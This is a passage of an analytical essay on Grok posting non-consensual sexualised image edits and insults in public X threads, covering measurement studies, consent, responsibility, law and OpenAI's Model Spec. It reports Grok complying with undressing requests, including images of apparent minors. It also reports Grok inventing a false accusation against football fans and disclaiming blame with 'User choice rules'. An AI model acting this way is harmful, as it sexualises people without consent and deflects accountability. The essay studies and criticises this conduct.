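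With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. The Center scaled these up to about 23,000, but allowing for chance alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

More importantly, none of these totals measures NSII. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It didn't look at the original photos or the requests, so it couldn't tell which images were edits, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, noted that adult content creators seemed to be driving a sizeable part of the visible feed.

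Even if one in ten of the 1.8 million images was non-consensual, Grok still posted 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. A video takes more work than an edited photo, but that difference is unlikely to matter to a victim who finds either beneath her own post.

### The Delft study

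Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring NSII because they examined the request and the original photo along with the result. They worked in four stages:

1. Ten research accounts opened Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the newest conversations. They collected about two million between 19 February and 27 March 2026.
2. The researchers kept the conversations in which Grok had generated an image, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of them.
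3. Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model, read each conversation and compared the images. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user had explicitly requested NSII and Grok had complied.
4. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526.

The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding the 57 cases in which requesters wrote as though they were the person pictured, the share is 2.94%.

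The reviewer rejected 42% of what the model had flagged, which suggests that estimates relying mostly on AI models may be unreliable. However, the January estimates used models for easier questions, such as whether someone was wearing a swimsuit. The researchers used one reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing material, so that person's judgement affects the whole result.

The model may also have missed cases. Fontana and colleagues think it missed few, because it found nearly all the NSII in a test set of 200 conversations. But only 100 of the 200 came from the more than 47,000 conversations that the model had labelled harmless. If one in a hundred of those 47,000 was NSII, the model missed about 470 cases, almost a third as many as the study confirmed. The true share could therefore be somewhat above 3%.

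The whole study took place after X's January restrictions, so it measured what Grok still produced despite them and can't show whether abuse had fallen. Its 3% isn't comparable with the 41% or 65% from January, because those figures include sexualised images that nobody had shown to be non-consensual. The daily share was usually in the low single digits and once rose slightly above 6%.

The researchers confirmed about 41 NSII cases a day in a sample of about 55,000 conversations a day. If Grok was still answering roughly 630,000 posts a day, as it did in the busy August week that Mei and colleagues measured, it was posting several hundred NSII replies every day.

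The study also classified what requesters asked Grok to change:

| Requested change | Share of NSII conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothes or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Less clothing or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Different or more transparent fabric | 14.7% |
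| Larger body parts | 10.3% |
| Shorter or more open garments | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A different facial expression or features | 5.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. An AI model assigned the labels from written summaries, so the percentages are approximate, but the ranking hardly changed under a stricter threshold.

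Swimwear is near the bottom, although bikinis had dominated the requests in January and X had named them in its announcement. The block may have worked for bikinis while other sexualised edits continued. The costume requests are especially hard for a word filter to catch, because a user could ask Grok to combine a photo of a person with a photo of an outfit. The written request and the photos don't have to be sexual in themselves, so the assistant needs to consider what the finished picture will show.

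Of the 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 were responsible for the confirmed cases. The nine most active accounted for 309 of those cases (20.3%), or about 34 each in just over five weeks, in a sample that covered only part of what Grok posted. X could have prevented many cases by suspending those nine accounts. But 669 users appeared only once, so banning repeat offenders would have left many victims unprotected.

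Most cases (85.9%) targeted one person. Of the targets, 80.9% were *feminine-presenting*, the researchers' term for how someone appears in the picture rather than how they identify. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. The remaining 16.7% had other roles. The annotators' disagreements showed that the boundaries between some of these groups are unreliable, but the results clearly don't fit the idea that users were mostly mocking the powerful.

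### Politicians and billionaires in bikinis

Some targets, though, were powerful. Donald Trump appeared in 20 of the Delft conversations, including one in which the user wanted him shown in a gothic rabbit costume, and Musk was also among the most frequent named targets. The Center's sample included sexualised images of Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. A requester could defend any of these as satire.

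On Declercq's definition, satire has to criticise something. A bikini edit of Busch doesn't comment on anything she did in office. Users were making the same request about thousands of other women, and the joke doesn't depend on anything particular to Busch.

A user can use clothes to make a point, for example by asking for a finance minister in a clown suit after a disastrous budget, or a billionaire in a crown after he demands a tax exemption. Swimwear can be satirical too. If a minister stayed at a beach resort during a flood, a cartoon could show him in swimming trunks on a sunlounger, floating down a flooded high street. The trunks refer to his holiday, and nothing about the picture is sexual. Making him oiled and muscular in a thong would sexualise him without adding to the criticism.

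When the UK communications regulator Ofcom posted a public statement on X, Grok replied with Ofcom's logo in a bikini, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. The joke was childish, but it sexualised no one because it depicted a logo, and a regulator can tolerate that kind of mockery.

Many people would find a picture of Trump in a bikini silly but a picture of a young actress in one sexual. Grok's behaviour may have reflected that difference for a time. NPR found that in early January it stopped posting images of scantily clad women but still sometimes posted images of men in bikinis. The distinction has some merit, since the joke about a male politician usually depends on how absurd he looks, and women receive far more of this abuse.

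The assistant should not make an exception for men, but should ask of every edit whether it puts a real person's body on sexual display. Nearly one in five targets in the Delft data were masculine-presenting, and a boy whose classmates pass round a picture of him in women's underwear won't be comforted to hear that it was meant to be funny. A change of pose can also turn a silly picture into a sexual one. An edit that puts someone in a chicken suit passes the test, but a bikini edit usually fails unless the target requested it or, as Musk did, chose to post that same picture.

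### Why consent decides and public status does not

The case for requiring consent even from public figures can be put in three steps:

1. Each person has the right to decide whether and how others may present their body sexually.
2. A public role exposes someone's conduct in that role to comment and ridicule, but it doesn't give this decision to the public.
3. A sexualised depiction of a public figure therefore needs that person's consent, just as one of a private person does.

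The fact that some public figures have already shown their bodies doesn't mean they have agreed to be sexualised by others. An actress who performs a nude scene has agreed to that scene, with a script and a director she could talk to, but not to sexualised depictions that strangers invent later.

Lawyers, money and supporters may reduce the harm to some public figures, but they don't make the depiction less wrong. Famous people also attract more requests. The two people named most often as targets in the Delft data, both American entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations. If women in politics withdrew from public life online, as many of McGlynn's interviewees did, voters would be worse off too.

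There is also a practical reason to base the decision on consent, which is that people seem to recognise a sexualising request more consistently than they recognise a public figure. The three Delft annotators who judged whether a conversation contained an NSII request agreed much more closely (kappa 0.725) than the two who judged public role, although the tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. An assistant that treats unverified consent as no consent will sometimes refuse a willing adult, but she can edit her own picture elsewhere.

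The best objection to requiring consent comes from political caricature. Satirists use sex and nakedness to strip powerful people of the dignity they hide behind, and they don't ask the target's permission. If consent had decided the Vienna case, Meischberger could have vetoed Mühl's painting. Under the same rule, a dictator could veto every rude drawing of himself. On this view, a rule meant to protect women like Yukari would also protect the people who least deserve it.

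The objection is right that the rule has a drawback. An assistant that followed it would refuse to produce something like Mühl's painting, and might refuse other sexual images that made a real political point. But a satire exception would do more harm, because the assistant would have to decide within seconds a question that divided the European judges, and any requester could claim the exception by adding the word "satire". Given whom users mostly chose as targets, many of the mistakes would harm women who had no part in politics.

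The rule also allows a lot of satire, because it covers sexualised depictions and not disrespect. An assistant can draw a president as the naked emperor of the fairy tale, in plain cartoon lines, because the nakedness represents his empty policy and isn't meant to arouse or sexually degrade. It can also draw a minister tucked up in bed with an oil barrel to mock his closeness to the oil industry.

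The hardest case is a politician who campaigns for strict sexual morality while having an affair. The joke is about sex, and a human cartoonist could defend a crude drawing of him having it. But the criticism is aimed at his hypocrisy, and if the affair is well documented, an assistant can mock that hypocrisy savagely in words or draw him hiding in a wardrobe in his campaign suit. This drawing loses some shock value, but anyone who thinks the shock is essential can still draw the crude version themselves.

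### Minors

An assistant shouldn't weigh any of these considerations when a sexualised depiction would show a minor. Only consent can justify such a picture of an adult, and a minor can't give it. No satirical point requires one either. Someone campaigning against abuse can describe what a tool does without making an example, which would be another abusive image of a real child. Such material is also illegal almost everywhere, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told NPR.

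Bouchaud manually checked the images from X that seemed to show people aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of whom appeared to be under five. Most of the other images showed teenagers, usually girls, who had posted their own photos with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Men then replied with their own requests. Bouchaud lists several under one post, some of them sexual, and Grok fulfilled them all. The Center's sample included a schoolgirl's selfie and pictures of four child actors. AI Forensics was still finding images of suspected minors from Grok's image generator on 19 January, after both restrictions.

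The difficulty of judging age from a photo is a reason to refuse requests for sexualised edits even when the target looks like an adult. In Bouchaud's sample, the women in Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5. An assistant that sexualises photos of anyone who looks like an adult will fail to protect girls who look older than they are. It can avoid guessing ages by declining to sexualise photos of real people in public threads.

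## Who is responsible for the reply

When people objected to the vulgar roasts of March 2026, Grok posted that it had only fulfilled the ask and that "User choice rules". In another reply, which Inside World Football quoted, it wrote, "No initiation of harm on my end." X had also pointed to its users in January, when the complaints were about images. Its safety team warned that it would treat anyone who prompts Grok to produce something illegal as though they had uploaded it themselves, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

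These statements aren't equally authoritative. The newsletter User Mag pointed out that Grok's "apologies" were only text that users had prompted, and that a chatbot can't admit wrongdoing or offer accountability. Its denials were also only prompted text, so "User choice rules" isn't company policy. X's warning is policy, but it doesn't go as far as Grok did, because it makes requesters responsible without ruling out that others are too.

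### The case for blaming only the requester

Human authors have made the stronger claim. Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026), an article in an American libertarian magazine, calls Grok "merely a tool" and finds it "nonsensical" to hold X or Musk responsible for what users prompt. One X user compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing. Musk was replying to that post when he gave his own version of the warning, as VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* reports. Spelled out, the argument is:

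1. Grok posts nothing about anyone until a user asks it to.
2. Grok has no will of its own and only carries out the request, as a pen does.
3. When someone does wrong with a tool, the person using it is responsible, and whoever made or supplied it is not.
4. So the requester alone is responsible for the reply.

The requester bears much of the responsibility, because they pick the target, often have a fair idea whether she agreed, and want the result. Blaming only the company would excuse the people using the nine accounts behind a fifth of the confirmed cases in the Delft study. Toolmakers should not have to answer for every misuse either, since under that rule nobody could sell cameras.

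But users don't always choose the subject of an assistant's reply. In May 2025, users who tagged Grok got off-topic replies about "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification", CBS News reported.

The bigger problem with saying that the requester alone is responsible is that two people can be responsible for the same act. If two people carry a stolen piano downstairs, both have stolen it, and neither is less guilty because the other had the idea. A defender therefore has to show that the operator did nothing wrong, and the comparison with a pen is meant to show this.

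### Where the comparison with a pen fails

*Complicity* means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar isn't complicit in a burglary he knew nothing about, but he is complicit if the customer tells him which house he plans to break into and he sells it anyway. A public assistant is closer to the second case, because it receives the request in plain words, often with the target's photo, before it does anything.

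The operator can be responsible for a reply even if the model is not. Complicity requires knowledge, and a language model may not know anything in the sense that a person does. Nobody at xAI read most of the requests, but the company had heard in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to undress women, and campaigners warned it again in August. A company that knows what users are asking for can't excuse itself by saying that its system answers them automatically and nobody reads the requests.

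The comparison also fails on *authorship*. Someone writing with a pen chooses every word, whereas a requester often leaves the words to the assistant. Two of the football requests that Reason describes differ in this respect. One user told Grok to roast "the brother killer Diogo Jota", who had died in a car crash with his brother. That user supplied the false accusation and Grok repeated it. The user who asked for the Liverpool post only named the Hillsborough disaster. He plainly wanted something vile and is to blame for that, but Grok added the false accusation against the fans.

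The gap between request and result is even wider with images. "Put her in a bikini" is five words, and the model has to invent the body, so requesters may get something they didn't ask for. Ars Technica noted that, under X's approach, a user could face suspension or legal liability for an unexpected output while X never had to account for it. If only requesters are responsible, then a fifteen-year-old who asks Grok to show her as a ballerina and gets back a sexualised picture is responsible for an abusive image of herself.

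Nobody can punish a model or make it pay damages, so responsibility for its part in a reply has to fall on the people who built and instructed it. xAI has at times accepted this. In July 2025 it traced a run of offensive replies to lines in its own system prompt. CBS News quoted Musk as saying that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts", which implies that an assistant shouldn't always do what users ask.

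People often think that a free adult's deliberate choice breaks the link between what a company did and the harm, but not when the choice was foreseeable and the company should have guarded against it. For example, a landlord who has known for months that the front door doesn't lock is partly to blame for a burglary.

X had a legal duty to look for such risks, because EU law requires the largest platforms to assess them every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. According to Lawfare, Musk said on 14 January 2026 that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors from Grok. Even if that was true,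 the press had been reporting on sexualised images of minors for nearly two weeks, so he could have asked about them.

The last difference is *control*. xAI trains the model, writes its instructions, chooses its filters and runs the account that posts the reply. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that this public account had weaker content rules than the private Grok app. Requesters could not have set these rules, which should be stricter for the public account because a bad reply does more damage in public.

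A requester also can't decide what the assistant does when it has no evidence of consent. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a test on 26 January, twelve days after X announced its block on such edits. Grok still edited a photo of a reporter, who had agreed to the test, to add a transparent bikini. It wrote that it didn't know who was in the photo, and "that's exactly why I treat this as fictional/fun image editing". That may not have been the real cause, but Grok made the edit without knowing whether the person had agreed. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz (2026), who audited 43 incidents and argues that limiting image generation to subscribers made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

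The requester is responsible for asking, and the operator is responsible for running a system that fulfils such requests and publishes the results. How much blame each deserves depends on the case. A requester deserves more if he falsely claims to be the person in a photo, or spends an evening getting round a decent safeguard. If the operator had taken every reasonable precaution, the comparison with a pen would be nearly right.

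Reason's article also raises a separate worry about fines. The UK regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for X would be over $380 million, according to the article. A company facing such a fine has a strong incentive to block lawful jokes too. This is a good argument for limiting an operator's liability to narrow kinds of content and to failures to take reasonable precautions, but it doesn't show that the operator has no responsibility.

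### United States

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers realistic AI fakes, or "digital forgeries". Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

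The Act counts an image as intimate only if it shows uncovered private parts or sexual conduct, so most bikini edits fall outside it. CBS News reported that in January the Act's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, called many of the AI-generated posts on X "a clear violation" of it, but that seems too strong for images of people in swimwear. The Act also criminalises publishing the image, and on X Grok's account does that, not the requester's. A prosecutor could argue that the requester caused the publication, knowing that the reply would be public, but Congress seems to have had in mind people who post the images themselves. The Act doesn't cover written insults.

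Anyone who sues the operator has to address Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". A person defamed in a post therefore generally has to sue its author rather than the platform. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

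It is unclear whether this protects an operator from claims over its own model's output. One argument against protection is that the company is at least partly responsible for words or pictures its model produced. The opposing argument is that the model only develops what the user put in, much as a search engine responds to a query. Some federal courts ask whether the service *materially contributed* to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, an operator would probably lose over the Hillsborough accusation, since Grok supplied it, but would have a better argument over the accusation against Jota. It would have a weak argument over an undressed photo, because the model drew the body, which is the unlawful part.

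Even without the protection, a plaintiff would need a legal claim such as defamation, and the First Amendment protects most ridicule of public figures.

### United Kingdom

British criminal law targets the people who make, request and share the pictures. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, or threatening to, was already an offence, even if the image was AI-generated. Creating such an image or requesting its creation became an offence on 6 February 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). A man who publicly tags Grok under a stranger's photo to request an intimate image can therefore commit an offence by asking. The law also covers more than the American Act because it can treat an image of a body covered only by underwear as intimate, though it is less clear whether a bikini image would count.

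The Online Safety Act separately requires the platform to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and swiftly remove such content once it knows about it. Ofcom can fine the platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

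These duties cover an AI model's output only if users share it with each other or find it through a search. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. But the same image falls under the Act once Grok posts it in a thread. In February the government announced it would make all chatbot providers responsible for preventing illegal output, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026).

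The Online Safety Act covers written mockery only when the mockery is itself illegal, for example because it stirs up racial hatred or amounts to criminal harassment, so the Act does not cover a cruel but lawful poem about an adult's looks.

### European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also regulates the platform, not the requester. Very large platforms must identify and reduce the *systemic risks* their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Whether a particular post is illegal usually depends on national law. These duties cover text as well as images, and a large volume of lawful abuse against women could qualify as a systemic risk even though no single post would. Platforms that breach the DSA can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

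Whether the DSA covers Grok depends on how closely Grok is tied to X. Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical links between them, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission seems to agree about the version built into X. A spokesperson told CBS News that its investigation covered that version but not the standalone app, because the DSA applies only to platforms the EU has designated.

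A new ban in the EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text, which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A friend's assurance that "she won't mind" does not meet this standard. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

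General-purpose image tools remain legal if they have adequate safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). How good the safeguards have to be is unsettled. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). The EU ban doesn't cover text, and bikini edits may escape it because they don't show intimate parts. It probably doesn't reach ordinary requesters, since the AI Act largely exempts people who use AI for personal purposes.

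| Law | Who can be liable | For what | Mockery in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Whoever publishes the image; the platform | Publishing an intimate image without consent; not removing it within 48 hours | Not covered |
| Section 230 (US) | Nobody, since it only limits liability | Protects services from claims over other people's content; unclear for a model's own output | Matters mainly for defamation |
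| Intimate image offences (UK) | Requesters and people who share | Creating, requesting, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent | Not covered |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | The platform | Not assessing or reducing the risk of illegal content | Only if illegal |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Very large platforms | Not assessing or reducing systemic risks | If illegal, or part of a systemic risk |
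| AI Act ban (EU) | Providers and professional users | Systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions without explicit consent | Not covered |

None of these laws puts all the responsibility on the requester, and most concern the company. They also leave the operator to decide how to handle most mockery and humiliation in public threads.

### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision about Grok. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January and has since narrowed it, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts that hadn't proved their age could still see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children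 from harmful content without making any findings. In October, it was concentrating on illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and was still gathering evidence. If it believes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation in February. It includes xAI as well as X, and covers how the company both developed and deployed Grok.

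The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, and Vergnolle still described it as open on 3 December. She regards it as a test of the DSA, because if regulators can't act over child sexual abuse material, where illegality is least in doubt, they are unlikely to manage with more contested content. Such cases are slow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also dated 3 December, announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements in proceedings that began in April 2024. At that pace, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028.

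According to Kapoor, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on 14 January that he would investigate whether xAI had violated state law. Oregon and Virginia sued in November.

Some targets have gone to court. *AI horror* (Mtembu, 2026) names Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, among those who made allegations about Grok in early January. She sued xAI in New York later that month, arguing that the product was unsafe by design. This kind of argument can help a plaintiff get past Section 230 because it concerns what the company built, not what a user said. xAI sued her in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to bring any claim there.

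The British MP Jess Asato makes a similar argument at the High Court in London. After she publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make images of her. Her claim also cites a video that she says depicted her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. She sued in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and in July she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that her lawyers argue the way xAI built and trained Grok made the content possible. If she wins, the court will have rejected the idea that only the requester is responsible. But an order protecting one politician wouldn't help other women much unless xAI chose to apply the same measures to everyone.

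xAI's parent company doesn't seem to expect users to bear all the costs. In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Companies have to warn investors about possible losses, so the figure isn't an admission of fault.

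### Whether regulation reduces the abuse

There is little evidence yet that new laws reduce this kind of abuse. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), whose work Fontana and colleagues summarise, studied three forums people used to generate NSII and found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity there. This is discouraging, but people who join a forum to make such images are probably more determined than someone on X who copies a request he has just seen, so a law could deter the X user without affecting the forums. Activity might also have grown faster without the regulation. And we can't infer from three forums how one large company would respond to the threat of a fine.

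The EU's ban also had a slow start. On 3 December, a day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. No regulator could have completed enforcement proceedings against a website by then.

Pressure on a single named company has had quicker results. X restricted Grok's image editing in January while several governments were threatening action, and it fixed its age checks as soon as Ofcom complained. Neither change required a regulator to reach a decision first. X may have acted partly because of the bad press, and CBS News and the Delft researchers found large gaps in the restrictions. Still, a regulator can easily reach X's lawyers, while the owner of a small nudification site may be anonymous and abroad.

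Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it hadn't fully enforced its existing ones. She is right that a ban achieves nothing by itself, but this one adds coverage of the standalone Grok app, which the Commission's DSA investigation leaves out. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Researchers could learn more from these rules than from the forums by repeating the Delft study's measurements on X in 2027 and comparing the results with its data from February and March 2026.

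## What published behaviour specifications say

Because the law leaves most mockery and humiliation in public threads to the operator, a target's protection depends heavily on AI companies' own documents. Behaviour specifications and system prompts shape what the model does, while usage policies set out what customers and users may do with it. A company can suspend people who break its usage policy, but by then a public assistant has posted the reply.

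OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, deserves the closest look because it includes worked examples of insults. It covers OpenAI's models both in ChatGPT and in other companies' products, so it would apply to a public assistant that ran on one of them. The clauses discussed first come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently on 29 October 2026.

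### OpenAI's levels of authority

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a *level of authority*, and the model should follow the instruction with more authority when two conflict. There are five levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. *Root* rules come only from the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies. Nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
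3. *Developer* instructions come from the company that builds a product on the model.
4. *User* instructions come from the person using the product.
5. *Guidelines* are defaults that context alone can override. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, it may swear without explicit permission.

OpenAI also places some of its own defaults at the user level, where only an explicit request from a user or developer can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", because people need to be able to predict what the model will do.

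In a public thread, the operator is the developer and the requester is the user. If the operator tells the model never to insult anyone who hasn't asked to be insulted, the requester can't override that. But the operator can also lift OpenAI's default for everyone by telling the model to insult anyone users name.

### Who may lift the rule against abuse

OpenAI's main rule on insults, "Don't engage in abuse", is a user-level default. The model should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise and the result breaks no other rule.

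Two of OpenAI's examples show how the rule works. In one, a user complains that a coworker types slowly. The model should sympathise, and a sarcastic joke about the coworker would violate the rule because the user didn't ask for one. In the other, a short and balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. OpenAI's preferred answer mocks his height and hairline with computer science jokes, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. In March 2026, OpenAI used the same kind of request to explain its levels of authority. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally follow that request over the weaker policy against abuse.

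That is a sensible way to treat the professor, who chose the joke and is the only person reading it. But OpenAI doesn't require the user who lifts the default to be the person insulted. Suppose one of his students tags a public assistant under his lecture announcement, describes him in the same words and asks for a roast. The student has given an explicit instruction, and being short or bald is not a protected trait. On a plain reading, the model should write the same jokes, even though the professor hasn't agreed to them and all his students can see them.

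OpenAI also tells the model to interpret instructions in light of what everyone involved, including third parties, would plausibly want. A defender of the rule could cite this guidance, since a model that took it seriously might turn the student down. But the guidance is meant to help with interpretation, and "roast my professor" needs little. The student wants the insult, the professor presumably doesn't, and an explicit instruction overrides the rule. Two developers could train models on this text and get opposite behaviour, and each could reasonably claim to have followed it.

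OpenAI's title for the example, "Roasting based on non-protected characteristics", adds to the uncertainty by suggesting that the roast is acceptable because baldness isn't a protected trait. Most readers would probably think it was acceptable because the professor asked for it. Both are true in the example, so a model can't learn from it which one matters. A second example, in which somebody else asked for jokes about the professor's hairline, would have settled the question.

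### Pretending to be the target

OpenAI is more suspicious of people's descriptions of themselves in its rule on political persuasion. This root-level rule forbids the model to tailor messages that manipulate the political views of a specific person or group. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments without tailoring them to a man like him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get round the rule by posing as their target.

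A student in a private chat can use the same trick with "roast me" by claiming to be their professor, then posting the jokes. OpenAI reasonably accepts that risk for jokes, because a model that required proof of identity before every roast would be useless. A public assistant can do a little better with text, because it can see who wrote the posts it is asked to mock.

In another example from the same rule, a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. The model must refuse, whatever the user or developer says. If the user only wanted to mock those insecurities in front of the neighbours, the weaker default against abuse would apply instead, and the user's request would be enough to override it. The model should still refuse if the mockery amounted to criminal harassment, because OpenAI has a root-level rule against helping with illicit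 behaviour.

### Limits that users can't lift

OpenAI bans hateful content about protected groups at root level, including insults and demeaning language based on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. In its example, a user who enjoys taunting a schoolmate for being gay asks for new ideas. The model refuses and offers to suggest ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. The rule would also protect the member of parliament with a stammer, regardless of his office. It wouldn't cover taunts about the schoolmate's cheap shoes, even though they might humiliate him just as much.

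OpenAI classes only sexual content involving minors as *prohibited*, meaning that the model should never produce it. This root-level ban covers both real and fictional minors. It also covers changes to material that the user supplies, such as sexualised edits of a girl's existing photo.

The position on adults is less clear. A system-level rule prohibits the model from producing erotica or depictions of non-consensual sexual acts, except in contexts such as science, news or art. In a comment on this rule, OpenAI says it is exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while drawing a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That would stop the worst requests, but OpenAI says at the start of the document that such comments don't directly instruct the model, and this one doesn't define a sexual deepfake.

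Many of the edits the Delft researchers found would be borderline under this rule. A see-through dress or a suggestive pose can sexualise a woman without making the image erotica in the usual sense. OpenAI says the public document doesn't include every detail of its policies, so its internal rules may be more precise. Still, NPR found in January 2026 that OpenAI's image tools could put real people in bikinis, which suggests that any strict limit was more permissive than a target would want.

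OpenAI's privacy rule, also at root level, is the strongest general protection for people outside the conversation. The model must not reveal private or sensitive information about someone, even if it is available online. For example, the model can give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. The rule would stop a public assistant from posting a target's home address during an argument, regardless of who asked.

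An exception for material that users supply themselves could undermine this in public. The model may translate, summarise or reformat such material even if it would normally be restricted, because the user already has it and the change adds little risk. OpenAI's example is a user who uploads an alumni directory and wants a table of names, class years and phone numbers. That is routine in a private chat, but if a public assistant posted the table beneath a quarrel between two alumni, it would give their phone numbers to everyone in the thread. OpenAI's exception covers information but not actions, so an operator could argue that publishing the table is an action, though the example gives the model no reason to stop.

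### A target without a role

These problems come partly from how OpenAI defines a conversation, as a list of messages, each from OpenAI, the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool. A person the others are discussing has no role of their own.

Suppose a man asks a public assistant to insult a woman, and she replies to him, "please leave me alone." If she doesn't tag the assistant, her post will probably reach the model as quoted text, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules. The model may treat her post as information about what she wants, but it doesn't have to obey her.

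If she does tag the assistant, she becomes a user with the same authority as the man. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally wins, so her objection would protect her only until he asked again. This rule makes sense when one person changes their mind mid-chat, but it works badly when two people want opposite things, because the more persistent one wins. An operator can fix this by turning her objection into a developer-level instruction that the man can't override.

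OpenAI also tells the model never to ask users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse. That advice appears in the rule on illicit behaviour, where it keeps the model from interrogating people who mention bombs or drugs. The model could still ask who is in a photo, because that is a question about a fact rather than intent, but the requester's answer would be weak evidence.

### The version of October 2026

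OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the latest version, says models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares it with the August 2026 version and says the five levels of authority remain.

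*Care* is the most relevant value here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and producing reliable results. 日本時事新聞 reports that this covers people who appear in the work as well as those who use it. That includes a professor who is the subject of a roast, so the model now has a stated reason to consider how the roast would affect him.

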